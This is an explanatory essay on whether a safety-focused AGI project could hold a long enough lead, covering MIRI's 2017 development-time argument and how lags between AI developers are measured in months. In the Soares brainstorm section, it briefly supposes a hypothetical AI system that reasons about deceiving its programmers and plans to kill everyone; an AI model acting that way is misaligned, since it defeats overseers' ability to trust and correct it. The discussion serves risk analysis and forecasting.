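# Capability gaps between frontier AI developers since ChatGPT, and whether a safe project could hold a long enough lead

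## The claim that a safe AGI project needs a long lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability in every cognitive area. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of how the US government might run AGI development itself, uses the term in this sense and acknowledges that such systems could arrive this decade. In *AI alignment*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) described alignment as research into how to build very advanced machine intelligences so that running them has good results in the real world. If this safety work takes extra time, a developer that does it will finish after an equally able developer that skips it, unless it started out ahead. The lead it needs depends on how much extra time the safety work takes and how long rivals need to catch up.

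OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built most of the strongest models since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, with xAI and Meta close behind. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached at a given date. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trail it, and they release many of their systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading American companies mostly keep their parameters on their own servers and sell access. Open-weight releases matter for any argument about leads because nobody can recall a published model. Once a follower releases one, everyone with enough hardware has that level of capability. So far the gaps between these developers have been months rather than years.

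The argument that a careful developer needs a large lead comes from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded and that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Nate Soares was its executive director in 2017, when most of the relevant texts took shape. He and Yudkowsky later wrote a book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title reflects what they expect from a project that gets alignment wrong.

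### The proposition of February 2017

Yudkowsky (2017) gave the argument its most precise form in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, which he published on 22 February 2017 on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. He worded the text's central claim as a proposition that readers could vote on.

On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky compares two ways of building advanced AI. A safe project hurries where it can but is careful enough to keep its chance of building an aligned system above 25%. A corner-cutting project takes every shortcut it can find and ends up with an unaligned superintelligence of unlimited scope. If both have the same ideas about how to make AI capable and similar computing resources, he claims, the safe project will ordinarily need "at least 50% longer serial time", or two years longer, "whichever is less".

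Serial time is the length of the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another, which project managers call the critical path. If ten engineers can each test a different component on the same day, the project uses ten person-days of labour but only one day of serial time. If each test depends on the result of the one before, ten tests take ten days however many engineers there are. Yudkowsky's claim is that a safe project has a longer critical path, and it cannot make up the extra calendar time just by hiring more people.

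The claim reduces to a short formula. Let T be the time that the corner-cutting project needs, in months. The required margin, meaning the extra time that the safe project needs, is then at least

M = min(T/2, 24).

| Corner-cutting project takes | Safe project takes at least | Required margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 36 months | 12 months |
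| 48 months | 72 months | 24 months |
| 96 months | 120 months | 24 months |

The formula therefore gives a margin of a year or more only if the reckless path would take at least two years, and the margin reaches its two-year cap when that path takes four. The margin for a short final push would be correspondingly small.

Suppose that the corner-cutting path to AGI takes 24 months and the safe path takes 36. If a safe project has an eight-month head start, it finishes in month 36, but its rival starts in month 8, finishes in month 32, and wins by four months. The safe project needs a head start of more than 12 months to finish first, even if the rival learns nothing from watching it.

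The proposition leaves open when to start counting T, and the margin depends a good deal on that choice. If T is counted from the founding of a company, it may be as long as a decade, and the margin is two years. If T is counted from when both projects know how to build AGI and only have to do it, T may be one year and the margin six months. Yudkowsky describes "development paths" that start from a common stock of ideas, which fits either reading.

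A safe project could need a longer or shorter lead than the proposition implies. A project can meet its definition of safe with a three-in-four chance of failure, and one that wanted 90% confidence would presumably need longer. The 50% is also a minimum. In a comment on the same page, Yudkowsky asked which experienced software manager would believe that a partly superhuman intelligence could be made safe and robust in only 1.5 times the time. But the proposition compares the safe project with a rival that cuts *all* possible corners. Real companies test their models and employ safety researchers, so the difference in development time between a more careful company and a less careful one could be smaller than the formula gives. The proposition also assumes that both projects have equally good ideas and equal computing power. A safe project with better ideas or more computers may finish first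 with no head start, and the later MIRI texts rely heavily on that possibility.

### Why careful work would take longer

Yudkowsky was writing for people who already accepted the orthogonality thesis, the view that a system of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so intelligence does not automatically bring good goals. Those readers agreed that alignment work was necessary but doubted that it would add much development time. His first argument draws on other kinds of engineering. On the Arbital page, he writes that, as far as he knows, projects normally take 50% longer when they strongly need any one of several properties. These include safety of any kind, the avoidance of a single catastrophic failure, and correct behaviour in new situations that allow one attempt and no rehearsal. An aligned AGI plainly needs several of these properties, and a project that needed even two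 would be extraordinarily lucky to take less than 50% longer.

His examples are mostly of machines and programs that have to work the first time. Engineers cannot repair a space probe after launch, so they check it far more than something within reach. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at about a hundred times the usual cost per line. OpenBSD, an operating system built mainly for security, had to stay smaller than the larger Linux projects, and he guesses that its developers spent well over 50% more time approving each part. He also says that surgeons work more slowly on people than they would on large plants if killing a tenth of the plants were acceptable.

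These comparisons are better evidence that safe development takes longer than of how much longer it takes. Several concern money or effort, and a hundredfold cost per line of code does not mean a hundredfold schedule, because a larger staff can do some of the extra work in parallel. Yudkowsky gives no measured durations. He qualifies several examples with "probably" and ends the one about nuclear power plants with a question mark. He also chose fields in which safety is famously expensive and included no projects where testing saved time by finding faults early, as a fair sample would.

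He attributes the delay to several ordinary causes. A system with strong safety demands needs extra modules and many small changes throughout the code. Developers need more rounds to shape it to a complicated target, each change passes through more approvals, and tests run longer. The safe project also cannot use a quick solution where one might be fatal, and this cause bears most directly on a race.

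He then lists shortcuts that he thinks a safe AGI project would have to refuse. It could let the system improve only small parts of itself that people do not vitally need to understand, so its programmers would have to write by hand what a reckless project would get from self-improvement. It could not use a large opaque neural network in a part of the design that people must be able to inspect. It would not run its code on rented cloud servers, because it would not trust the provider with the code or the system with a close connection to the internet. Humans would approve every major action, which would limit how fast the whole system could work. The team might also train a separate AI on different data to inspect the main one. It would stop work when it got a strange result that a less careful team would patch and move past.

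Yudkowsky argues that anyone with a concrete plan for alignment will bring a list like this, though not necessarily this one, because nobody knows beforehand which part of a new design will fail. He compares the problem to the O-rings on the Space Shuttle. Engineers could have strengthened those seals alone if they had known they were the weak point, but without that knowledge, only extra strength everywhere would have helped.

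Yudkowsky also suspects that people who expect alignment to be quick are committing the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. He recalls an experiment in which students gave nearly the same completion dates for the best case as for the average case, then finished slightly later than their worst-case dates. He asks whether a manager would believe that a mission-critical feature touching every part of a program could add only 10% to the development time, and says alignment could be easy in theory and still take 50% longer in practice.

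The planning fallacy is a good reason to distrust optimistic schedules, but a weaker reason to expect a higher ratio between the two projects' timelines. The corner-cutting project has optimistic schedules too. If both overrun by the same factor, the safe project still takes 1.5 times as long, and only the gap in months grows. The ratio rises only if people underestimate safety work by more than they underestimate the rest. Yudkowsky thinks they do, since the hard part of safety work is predicting how the system will behave under conditions that nobody can test in advance. His evidence is the history of AI, in which problems such as computer vision looked like a summer's work and took decades. That history includes ordinary capability work, so it suggests delays for both projects.

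### MIRI's statement and its members' numbers

MIRI as an organisation made a less specific claim. In its December fundraiser post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. To reach one, humanity would need a stable period in which to work out what it wants, and before that somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", when a new AGI could cause a catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was for one project to build an aligned AGI with the bare minimum of abilities and use it for a small set of science and engineering tasks. The project would have to be "operationally adequate", with strong security, trustworthy command and a heavy emphasis on alignment, and have "a large enough lead" to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions.

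That passage contains no number of months or years. The only duration nearby is in a point about design. MIRI did not expect most approaches to AGI to be alignable afterwards without "long, multi-year delays", so it wanted developers to steer early towards designs that people can understand. Delays of that length could exceed the two-year cap in the Arbital formula, but they would not contradict it, because Yudkowsky set a minimum. An earlier document, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), gives no lead time either. In it, MIRI said it would keep some of its exploratory research private for the year, partly to avoid bringing AGI closer and leaving less time for alignment.

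The phrase "more than a year of lead time" has a different origin. In July 2017, at Nick Beckstead's request, Soares listed problems that might force a leading team to use up its advantage, and he later posted the list as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. According to an explanatory note on that page, "Nate and Eliezer" expect that humanity needs a highly safety-conscious group with a big enough resource advantage that it might get to AGI over a year before anyone else. Part of that advantage would be unpublished ideas, and the group would also need enough secrecy to avoid losing its technical lead at once. The figure is therefore somebody else's summary of what Soares and Yudkowsky believe. MIRI also labels some of its more recent publications as the opinions of their named authors and not of the whole institute.

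Soares lists problems that might take a safe project months to solve. He imagines a company, DeepAI, that understands how to build a general learning system and could have it improving itself recursively within a year if it did not care about the consequences. The team then tries to make the system safe. It wants an alarm for certain kinds of thought, but the system's internal processes are too opaque to classify. When the team forbids reasoning about deceiving humans, the system loses the ability to ask its programmers clarifying questions. The programmers can separate the tangled parts only by taking the system apart by hand or retraining it from the start, and Soares says either would take "many months of effort." If the reckless path takes one year, the Arbital formula implies a margin of at least six months, which two or three of these problems in succession would use up.

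Soares warned against reading the list as a time budget. He called it narrow, the first things that came to mind on one day, and wrote that the real difficulty comes earlier. A team might look into its system with crude tools, find it planning to kill everyone, and have no idea how to change it. In that case extra months would help little, and the idea of a required margin would stop being useful, because it assumes that a safe path exists and merely takes longer. The disagreement with more hopeful researchers is largely about whether alignment consists of known kinds of repairs, in which case a longer lead makes a project safer, or needs an understanding that nobody has, in which case a lead only gives the project a chance to find it in time.

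Yudkowsky's most detailed figures on lead time are in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which he wrote in November 2017 and kept private for more than four years. It answers an AI researcher's question about what a good AGI project would look like, and lists six requirements: trustworthy command, closed research, strong security, commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of alignment, and enough resources. Under resources, he asks for whatever mix of computing power, talent and unpublished insight would produce "a 1+ year lead over less cautious competing projects". On his scale, an "improving" project can get an unusual goal done a year or more before the general field. An "adequate" one has a two-year lead on everyone, and it should not be obvious that competitors could catch up even by concentrating on the same target. The top level,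 labelled "unrealistic", is a single global project that can take ten or more extra years over alignment.

In 2017 he saw DeepMind as the one obvious candidate for adequate resources, with OpenAI further behind on several counts. He believed that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had been trying to build such an advantage until OpenAI's founding made openness fashionable and started an arms race.

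### How soon others would follow

*Six Dimensions* puts as much weight on keeping a lead secret as on its size. Yudkowsky's main scenario includes at least one year in which the leading project has an AGI that it cannot yet safely use to stop others from building a dangerous one. During that year, anyone with the code could remove its safety measures, run it at full power and destroy the world, so a theft or leak would end the lead immediately. Even if only key ideas leaked, a rival might be able to build an unaligned system with a tenth of the labour and in less time. The Arbital comparison assumes that both projects have the same ideas from the start, whereas in this scenario a rival could get them late and still overtake the leader.

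The safe project has to finish first and then use its AGI to prevent the next project from building an unaligned one. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act. The lead has to cover the time the act takes as well as the required margin, so the margin in the table understates the lead his strategy needs.

In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to. He argued that computer chips are spreading and better algorithms are steadily being published, so weaker and weaker groups can reach the same point. If the strongest developers all agreed to hold back, he wrote, that would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. Elsewhere in the essay the interval is shorter, and Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world six months after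 a more careful group declines to. He gives no calculation for any of these figures, and the six months seems to be an illustration.

The essay also suggests that much of the delay comes from ignorance. Yudkowsky thought that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future containing the simple methods that turn out to work. Alignment research finished before the final stage of the race therefore shortens the lead a safe project needs, and MIRI was trying to do that research in 2017. By 2022, according to comments by Rob Bensinger of MIRI under *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky and Soares thought their own efforts had failed.

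Bensinger also quoted Yudkowsky's estimate that, in the best case, with many social difficulties already resolved, only a very few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years. The two-year lead that Yudkowsky had called adequate in 2017 equals the upper end of that range.

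## How a gap between models is measured in months

Yudkowsky's margins and deadlines are lengths of time, but evaluators record AI models' test scores. To compare the leads of real companies with the margin in the Arbital formula, someone has to convert those scores into dates. The result depends on which tests they choose, which date they count from and which models they can see. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, published estimates ranged from about two to about eight months behind the frontier.

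### From scores to dates

The basic method is to score the follower's model, find the earliest leading model that scored at least as high, and subtract that model's release date from the follower's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) writes this as D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model matched or beat its score.

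The scores can come from one benchmark or from many. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, Epoch estimates a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with ability. It then gives each model the ability value that best fits all its available scores. This puts models on the same scale even if they were tested on partly different benchmarks. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150.

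For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1 with open weights on 7 April 2026, and the model's ECI is 149.94. The earliest leading model at that level was GPT-5, at 150.00, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. GLM-5.1's lag is therefore eight months.

The gap can also be measured in points on a single day. On 7 April the strongest public model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.73, which was 7.8 points more than GLM-5.1. If the frontier gains r points a year, a gap of G points corresponds to 12G/r months. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that speed, 7.8 points correspond to 6.7 months. Non-reasoning models advanced by only 6 points a year, and at that speed the same gap would correspond to almost 16 months.

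Even with the scores fixed, the lag depends on the choice of dates. When Epoch AI compares China with the United States, it counts from the last day on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one, treating scores within one point as equal. For GLM-5.1 that day is 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which has an ECI of 153.45. The lag is then 4.6 months, rather than the eight months since GPT-5's release, because nobody improved much on GPT-5 for three months. Both figures are correct, but the shorter one measures how recently the frontier was no better than GLM-5.1. A project hoping to use its lead would want the longer one, which measures how long the leaders had that level of ability to themselves.

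Models improve in jumps, so a follower's model nearly always falls between two leading models in capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a Substack essay, describes several ways to measure the lag. An analyst can count from the release of the leading model just below the follower's, which overstates the lag, or from the one just above, which understates it, or interpolate between them. An analyst can also fit a trend line to each side's best models and measure how many months apart the lines reach the same capability. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they smooth out the effect of release dates, but concedes that they hide sudden changes in either direction. The choice of method moved the estimate for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's model of July 2026, from between 4.4 and 5.3 months to 6.1 months.

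Averaging the lag over time also gives a longer figure than measuring it on release days. If a follower releases a model three months behind the frontier and then nothing for another three months, its best model ends up six months behind, and its lag over the period averages about four and a half months. yaroslavvb measures only on the days when a new open-weight model beats all earlier ones, when the lag is at a low point. Epoch calculates the lag for every day and averages the results.

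All these figures are backward lags, meaning how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level. A leader wants to know the forward lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. If the leader gains r points a year and the follower gains s, a gap of G points is a backward lag of 12G/r months and a forward lag of 12G/s months. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. With a gap of 8 points, a leader gaining 14 a year and a follower gaining 10, the backward lag is about 7 months and the forward lag is nearly 10. scaling01's trend lines gave a backward lag of about 6 months between the US and China in July 2026 and a forward lag of 11. The forward lag is a forecast that assumes the follower keeps improving at its present rate.

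### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the US government. It evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded, in results published on 1 May, that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI borrowed its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A group of students answers a set of questions, and a statistical model works out from the pattern of right and wrong answers how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

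p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, meaning the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing it, are e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ, where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels in the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their abilities. A single number can therefore describe the gap between them.

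CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points multiply the odds by three. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released one day earlier, scored 1260, each with an uncertainty of 28 points either way. The difference of 460 points makes GPT-5.5's odds 3 to the power 2.3 as high, or about 12 times. (A later cyber assessment, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), equates 400 points with a factor of ten, as in chess ratings, and on that rule the ratio is about 14.)

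| Chance that V4 Pro solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The twelvefold ratio applies to one task at a time, and the gap between average scores on a whole benchmark looks smaller. On CAISI's hardest hacking test, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times as high. A benchmark usually contains some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that both nearly always fail, which narrows the gap between their averages.

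To convert 800 points into a date, CAISI compared V4 Pro with earlier American models and found that it performed much like GPT-5, released the previous August. CAISI also used 35 models and 16 benchmarks to fit one straight line through the best American models of each period and another through the best Chinese models. The American line is roughly eight months ahead.

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier, though in the text of the report the company put itself three to six months behind the best models. CAISI's results showed a clearer gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. It gave Opus 4.6 a score of 999, which means the model's odds of success on any given task were about three times V4 Pro's.

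CAISI's results on its nine benchmarks show where the disagreement comes from. Two of the benchmarks were held out so that developers could not train on the questions. One was the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The other was PortBench, an unpublished benchmark built by CAISI in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

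| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
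| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on the first three tests, but on the last six it averages 88% to Opus 4.6's 87%. The last six results alone would support DeepSeek's claim to be level with a two-month-old model. The two software tests allow the cleanest comparison because they cover the same subject. V4 Pro is 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 behind on the held-out one.

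A model would produce this pattern if it had trained on public questions or on tasks much like them. It would also do so if it was weak at unfamiliar, many-step work, since PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 differ from the mathematics tests in other ways besides secrecy. CAISI's figures don't show which explanation is right. The hacking test is also weaker evidence than it appears, because CAISI built it from 285 challenges on a platform run by Arizona State University, did not count it among the held-out tests, and estimated part of V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks.

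The estimated lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, and the benchmarks within each subject equally. Counting only these nine tests, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test each carry a fifth of the total weight and PortBench a tenth, so the three tests on which V4 Pro did badly make up half. If CAISI had weighted all nine equally, those three would have made up a third. Weighting subjects equally is reasonable, but another evaluator could reasonably have chosen different weights and found a shorter lag.

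Critics questioned the evaluator as much as the method. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. It contrasted CAISI's chart, in which the American lead widens, with the index of Artificial Analysis, a private company that ranks models, where the gap has stayed about the same. In a Hacker News thread, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter read the results as a sign that DeepSeek tunes its models for public tests. The commenter added a less charitable reading, that the US government is reporting that US models do best on tests only it can run. The commenter also noted that an evaluator can unintentionally bias a comparison by fixing the bugs that hurt some models and missing those that hurt others, and would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluator had reached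 the opposite conclusion.

CAISI had answers to some of these criticisms. It fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. It ran V4 Pro on processors it rented itself, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check its setup. An independent foundation owns the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the charge that nobody else can run the tests applies much more to PortBench than to the other benchmarks. But outsiders cannot check PortBench until CAISI publishes the full description it has promised, and CAISI had also put off a detailed account of its statistical method.

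Another objection is that CAISI's formula gives every task the same slope, which treats all tasks as equally good at telling strong models from weak ones. The formula also reduces each model's ability to a single number, which suits V4 Pro badly. V4 Pro is nearly level with the best American models in mathematics but far behind them in abstract reasoning, and its score of 800 averages over this difference.

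### The main series

Epoch has published the longest records. Its comparison of countries, with data to December 2025, found that American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed them by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

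Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight models with the frontier gives shorter lags. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 ECI points. A newer edition, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, gives four months, or 8 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published in November 2026, cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites a September estimate by Mozilla of a three-to-six-month lag for open-weight models in general.

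| Data up to | Source | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese model, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
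| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, on its release | 3.4 months |
| Late 2026 | Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Chinese models are seven months behind and open-weight models only three or four, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights. Part of the difference is that the open-weight series includes Meta, whose Llama 3.1 405B was ahead of the best Chinese open models on the ECI in the summer of 2024. The rest probably comes from Epoch's rules, which for the Chinese series require a score within one point of the leading model's.

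For its 2026 open-weight series, Epoch AI accounts for uncertainty by resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating every model's score each time. If an open-weight model beats an older frontier model in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. The lag is measured from the most recent frontier model matched in this way. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The 5% rule also shortens the measured lag for open-weight models with few benchmark results, because their more uncertain scores make the threshold easier to reach.

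The editions are not quite comparable, because Epoch recalculates the whole scale as new results come in. OpenAI's o3 was 5.8 points below GPT-5 in the October 2025 tables, but the two models were 2.7 points apart in the May 2026 tables. The change in the average gap from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that the gap grew. The two averages also cover very different stretches of time.

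The Artificial Analysis index tends to produce the shortest lags. Using a snapshot of the index from 17 June 2026, yaroslavvb matched V4 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 2.2 months earlier. That was the smallest lag for any record-setting open model, and the largest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. yaroslavvb applied the current version of the index to every model, including those from 2023, and warns that its tests are hard enough to leave the oldest models bunched near the bottom, where their order is noisy.

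The index is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100, and according to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight. scaling01 considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability. Artificial Analysis also revises the index, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models fell slightly further behind after a revision in autumn 2026 that added new tests, including one for how often a model makes things up.

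CAISI's eight-month estimate and Artificial Analysis's two-month estimate are for the same model in the same spring. A project worried about a rival would want to know which lag applies to the abilities that matter in a race, but it can't learn that from a general index.

### Why percentages mislead

Newspapers more often report a score gap, usually as a percentage. The widely repeated figure of 2.7% for the American lead as of March 2026 comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The scores behind it come from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, 39 more than the best Chinese model, a lead of 2.7%.

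A model rated d points above another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, or about 56% for a 39-point lead. DeepSeek's best model, at 1,424, was 79 points behind Anthropic's and would win about 39% of the votes against it.

The percentage lead is meaningless because the zero on a rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, each model would win exactly as often as before, but the American lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. The win rate is therefore the better summary, but it doesn't measure the lag in months. Finding the lag requires identifying the first American model that was as good as the Chinese one on the same scale and comparing their release dates.

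Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, published a similar number in October 2026. Its analyst Robert Lea found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3% on the benchmark LiveBench, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or about 3% of Anthropic's score. The DeepSeek model lost 18.9 points out of 100 and the Anthropic model 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more.

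LiveBench scores have a real zero, but they also have a ceiling, and near the ceiling a score gap shrinks even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose a leader's ability rises by one unit every six months on CAISI's curve σ, and a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly six months later.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
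| 6 | 73% | 50% | 23 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 88% | 73% | 15 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 95% | 88% | 7 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 98% | 95% | 3 points | 6 months |

The fourth column alone suggests that the follower had nearly caught up. The LiveBench leader is still well below 100, so the ceiling may explain only a little of the fall from 15% to 3%, and DeepSeek may have gained real ground on that test. Lea's percentages don't show how much. Lea does not conclude that Chinese companies will overtake American ones, and Mint notes that only three of the fifteen models in the LiveBench ranking were Chinese.

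Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the previous year consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian attributes this more to anxiety about losing a race than to bad arithmetic, though a falling percentage gap probably adds to that anxiety.

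### What public scores leave out

Every lag in the table is based on tests of released models, which biases the estimates in several ways. Most of these biases make the follower look closer to the leader than it is.

Developers know which public tests journalists and customers will look at. Some of the questions and answers are on the internet and end up in training data by accident. A developer can also raise a model's score without copying any questions, by training on similar tasks or adjusting the model until it does better on the test. Epoch AI says its figures probably understate the gap, partly since open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. V4 Pro's results on the two software tests fit that explanation.

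Private tests can have the opposite bias. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the company that runs it, while anyone can test an open-weight model on their own machines. A "private" test may therefore be less private for closed developers than for open ones. ARC-AGI-2 is only semi-private for a related reason, since a limited number of outside parties may have seen the tasks. If the leading companies had learned anything from such exposure, their scores would be too high and the measured lag too long. Separately, if an evaluator rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, a badly configured server can make the model perform worse than it should. CAISI avoided that risk by running V4 Pro itself.

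A follower's lag also varies by field, which an average doesn't show. On CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored above Opus 4.6, a model then less than three months old, so its lag in mathematics was much shorter than its average lag. In cybersecurity, *Import AI 465* (Clark 2026) reports a British government estimate that the best open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in 2026, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. A follower might be dangerous in one field long before it catches up overall, or it might match the leader on most tests but lack the one ability that speeds up AI research.

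The size of the gap also depends on price. CAISI looked for an American model similar to V4 Pro in ability and price, and only GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI had released five weeks earlier, met its criteria. V4 Pro scored 800 to GPT-5.4 mini's 749 and was cheaper to run on five of seven tests. DeepSeek was therefore roughly level with the frontier among inexpensive models, and the eight-month gap is its distance from the best model at any price. scaling01 thinks that cost makes the real gap larger, because American companies have more processors and can run many more copies of a good model. That seems right for a contest between whole companies or countries, though benchmarks don't measure this difference in resources.

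The last bias affects estimates of leads most directly. Companies finish models before releasing them, and the public frontier includes only the models they have chosen to sell. Epoch's table gives two dates for o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement instead of the release adds almost four months to the lag of any model that later matched o3.

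The delay was longer for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to scaling01, the company's employees could use it from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic launched it on 7 April through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, a public model with about the same estimated ability, followed on 9 June. Anthropic therefore had that level of ability in-house about three and a half months before the public did. This estimate is rough because scaling01 had to derive Mythos Preview's ECI from other scores, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the February version was identical to the one it launched.

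Followers hold models back too, so the public lag does not simply need the leader's delay added to it. If the leader keeps a finished model in-house for a months and the follower keeps its own for b months, then

internal lag = public lag + a − b.

If the public lag is five months, and the leader waits three and a half months to release a model while the follower waits one, the internal lag is seven and a half months. Outsiders rarely know either delay, and the difference between them can change from one model to the next. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing could account for about a month of the American delay.

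A careful leader may therefore appear less far ahead on these measures than a careless one. If it spends three extra months testing a finished model before release, and its rival releases at once, the gap between their public releases shrinks by three months, even though the leader is still just as far ahead in what it knows how to build.

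## GPT-4's year in front and the shorter leads that followed

OpenAI's GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, held the longest public lead since ChatGPT. It scores 125.82 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and no model scored higher until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at 126.86. Epoch AI dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, which gives GPT-4 352 days at the top. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

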